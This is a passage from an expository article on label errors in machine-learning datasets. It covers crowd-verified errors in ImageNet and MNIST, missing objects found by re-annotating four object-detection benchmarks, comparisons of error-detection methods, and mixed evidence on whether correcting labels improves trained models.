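| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% | – |

The last column is much lower because the workers reached no majority on many of the "errors." In IMDB, this was true of 552 of the 725 confirmed errors, so someone reading the reviews might call most of them ambiguous rather than mislabeled.

MNIST has the lowest confirmation rate, 15%, although Zhu and Cangelosi found problems with 80% of the MNIST digits they inspected. This difference doesn't show that self-influence is better than confident learning, because the figures measure different things. The 80% is from the top 0.03% of the training images and includes ambiguous digits, while the 15% is from the top 1% of the test images and includes only those where most workers did not support the label.

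Like the lone Finnish email, some of the false alarms were unusual examples with correct labels. One was a picture of an airplane taken from inside the cockpit, and another showed only a small part of an old sewing machine.

To estimate what the detector had missed, Northcutt and colleagues asked experts to review one flagged and one unflagged image from each ImageNet class where possible. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd workers, and discussed the 23% of images on which they first disagreed. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones.

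The detector flagged only 11% of the images, so these rates imply that it found roughly a quarter of the errors. Over half of the errors in the unflagged group were images that fit both the recorded label and another one. If only images with a clear correction are counted as errors, the detector found about 40% of them. Both figures are far below the recall that detectors typically reach with uniform flips, and checking only the flagged images would not have revealed this shortfall.

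### Missing objects in photographs

In object detection, a label is a box around an object together with the object's class. A dataset can therefore contain an error that ordinary classification data cannot, which is an object that nobody labeled. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* describes a new annotation of four standard datasets. KITTI and Cityscapes show street scenes, while COCO and Pascal VOC show everyday scenes. Crowd workers did the job in three stages:

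1. For each image and class, annotators marked a point on every object that might belong to the class. Three rounds followed one another, and in each one the annotator saw the earlier points and added any that were missing.
2. Other annotators drew a tight box around the object at each point. Two people worked on each object in turn.
3. At least 11 annotators chose a class for each box, which produced a soft label. Unclear objects went to another 11 people.

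The researchers then used statistical methods to correct the soft labels for bias, and experts removed duplicate boxes. They compared the resulting labels with the original annotations and found three types of error. The counts below include every error whose soft label gives the object a probability of at least 0.5.

| Dataset | Original boxes | New boxes | Missing objects | Badly placed boxes | Wrong classes |
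|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 22,710 | 7,167 | 1,026 |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 16,219 | 7,736 | 254 |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 3,654 | 2,210 | 52 |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5,249 | 2,385 | 85 |

Missing objects are the most common error in all four datasets, and wrong classes are rare. Some missing objects are not mistakes under the original rules, because KITTI annotators were told to ignore certain regions and COCO annotators could mark a crowd as one group. Many of the others are small or hard to recognize. COCO has 16,219 missing objects, but only 2,685 of them are at least 40 pixels high and have a probability of at least 0.8.

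Experts checked both sets of annotations on several hundred images per dataset. The original annotations missed 11% to 42% of the visible objects, and the new ones missed 4% to 12%. A detector that correctly points out an object the new annotations missed would be counted as wrong. The new annotations did not measurably improve the class labels. In another expert check, 3.0% to 4.4% of the new classes were wrong, compared with 1.4% to 3.9% of the original ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

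The researchers also used the third stage to measure how suggestions affect reviewers. Annotators were shown the class from the first stage as a proposal, so the researchers had other people label a small set of objects without one. Showing a proposal raised the share of votes for the proposed class by 16.8 percentage points on kitchen objects in COCO and 7.0 points on Pascal VOC, but changed it by −1.8 points on KITTI. The statistical correction reduced the first two figures to 7.2 and 3.2 points. Bias from suggestions therefore seems to depend on how easily people confuse the classes, and unsure reviewers tend to accept the proposed class.

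### Why good detectors did worse here

The researchers used the new annotations to test three published methods for finding label errors. They also tested a simple baseline that takes every object a detector predicts where the dataset has no matching box, and ranks these predictions by the detector's confidence. The table shows each method's F1 score at its best possible cutoff, which a developer without the new annotations could only approximate.

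| Dataset | Detector confidence | Loss inspection | ObjectLab | MetaDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 59.3% | 22.9% | 36.9% | 24.3% |
| COCO | 43.5% | 19.2% | 30.8% | 31.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 44.1% | 9.6% | 25.7% | 36.1% |
| Cityscapes | 34.2% | 26.0% | 29.7% | 28.1% |

The simple baseline scored highest on every dataset. It essentially ranks by residual, because the recorded value for an unlabeled object is 0 and the prediction is the detector's confidence. On COCO, it scored 43.5%, with a precision of 38% and a recall of 51%.

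Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) introduced loss inspection, which adds up a detector's losses for the position and class of each object, in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*. They altered 20% of the labels in two datasets, one of letters pasted into photographs and one of driving scenes in clear daylight. They divided the changes equally among deleted boxes, wrong classes, shifted boxes and boxes moved to the wrong image. The summed loss detected these planted errors with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.999 and beat detector confidence in every test.

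Some of the contrast arises because F1 depends on how rare errors are, while AUROC doesn't. On the driving scenes, an AUROC of 0.96 corresponded to an F1 score of only about 55%, even though the errors were planted. In the later comparison, the loss method also used a different detector from the others, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

The mix of errors also affects the results. Only a quarter of the planted errors were missing objects, compared with about two-thirds of the real errors in COCO and almost three-quarters in KITTI. Schubert and colleagues ran into this problem when they inspected the 200 highest losses in several real datasets. Only 24.5% pointed to an error in COCO and 11.5% in Pascal VOC. Many of the rest were correctly labeled objects that the detector had overlooked, which produced a very large loss. When the researchers kept only predictions that matched no recorded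 box, precision rose to 61.0% in COCO and 71.5% in Pascal VOC. The same restriction gave 97% precision on a company's own pictures of car parts.

The detector-confidence baseline in the newer study ranks only boxes that don't match a recorded one, which suits datasets where most errors are missing objects. The confidence ranking that Schubert and colleagues tested on planted errors also included boxes that did match, so the two studies can't show how the newer baseline would do on planted errors. They do suggest that a method designed for four equally common types of error can do worse than a simple one aimed at the most common type.

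Where an error falls is probably just as important. Deleting boxes at random removes the labels of many large, obvious objects, which a detector will find again with high confidence. The objects that people miss tend to be small, partly hidden or in a crowd, and detectors have trouble with these too. Mazur, Roberts and Leins (*Neurocomputing*, 2026) similarly found artificial label noise easier to detect than real noise in 3D data.

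### Whether correcting labels improves models

Removing or correcting suspicious labels sometimes improves a model a great deal and sometimes not at all. The next table lists results from studies that changed the training data and measured the retrained model's performance.

| Study | Change to the training data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry and colleagues | Removed flagged chest X-rays after planting 10% errors | Test error fell by 33.8% |
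| Bejan and colleagues | Kept only the best-scoring 10% of sentence pairs from the web | BLEU score rose from 21.4 to 30.5 |
| Pleiss and colleagues | Removed 13% of CIFAR-100 | Test error fell from 33.0% to 31.8% |
| Pleiss and colleagues | Removed under 3% of ImageNet | No improvement |
| Wu and colleagues | Relabeled 100 examples in each of six datasets | F1 rose by 0.021 on one dataset and by less than 0.006 on the others |
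| Bejan and colleagues | Removed 10% of a question-answering dataset | F1 fell from 64.0 to 63.1 on questions from the same source |
| Dobles Montalvan and colleagues | Removed 7,598 of 870,514 apps | No improvement |

The two large gains came from data with planted errors and from web data that were mostly poor. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* also reports a positive result on four image datasets. Its methods combine confident learning with measures of the network's uncertainty, such as how much its predictions vary when random units are switched off. Training without the examples they flagged as mislabeled gave higher accuracy than training on all of them.

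Planted errors also let researchers estimate the most that correction could gain, because they can train on the data before and after the damage. When Schubert and colleagues altered 20% of the labels, their detectors' mean average precision, a standard score for object detection, fell by 0.2 to 1.2 points on the pasted letters and by 1.8 to 3.9 points on the driving scenes. Undoing every change would therefore have gained at most 3.9 points. If only 1% or 2% of the labels were wrong, the possible gain would presumably be much smaller and hard to distinguish from random differences between training runs.

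A null result can also come from errors in the test labels. If these are the same kinds of error as in the training labels, as they may have been in the app study, a model that has learned the right labels can score lower.

Northcutt and colleagues looked for this effect by evaluating 34 existing ImageNet models on corrected test labels. The overall ranking hardly changed, but the ranking on the 1,428 images with a clear correction nearly reversed. On those images, NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the dataset's systematic errors more closely.

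The way the researchers selected the images may explain part of the reversal. They used a ResNet-50's predictions to flag labels and suggest replacements, and an image had a clear correction only if the workers accepted the suggestion. That favors the ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and perhaps similar networks such as ResNet-18. Images with a clear correction make up only 2.9% of the test set after removing those whose right label remained unclear. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if that share were 9%.

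Scoring the same object detectors against new test annotations changed some results drastically. On KITTI, YOLOv8-L, which had trained on the original labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7 in average precision. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from the names of their classes, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first among six detectors. The researchers think that the new boxes turned many of its apparent false alarms into correct detections, while the detectors trained on KITTI had adapted to what its annotators left out. On COCO and Pascal VOC, Grounding DINO came first with either set of annotations.
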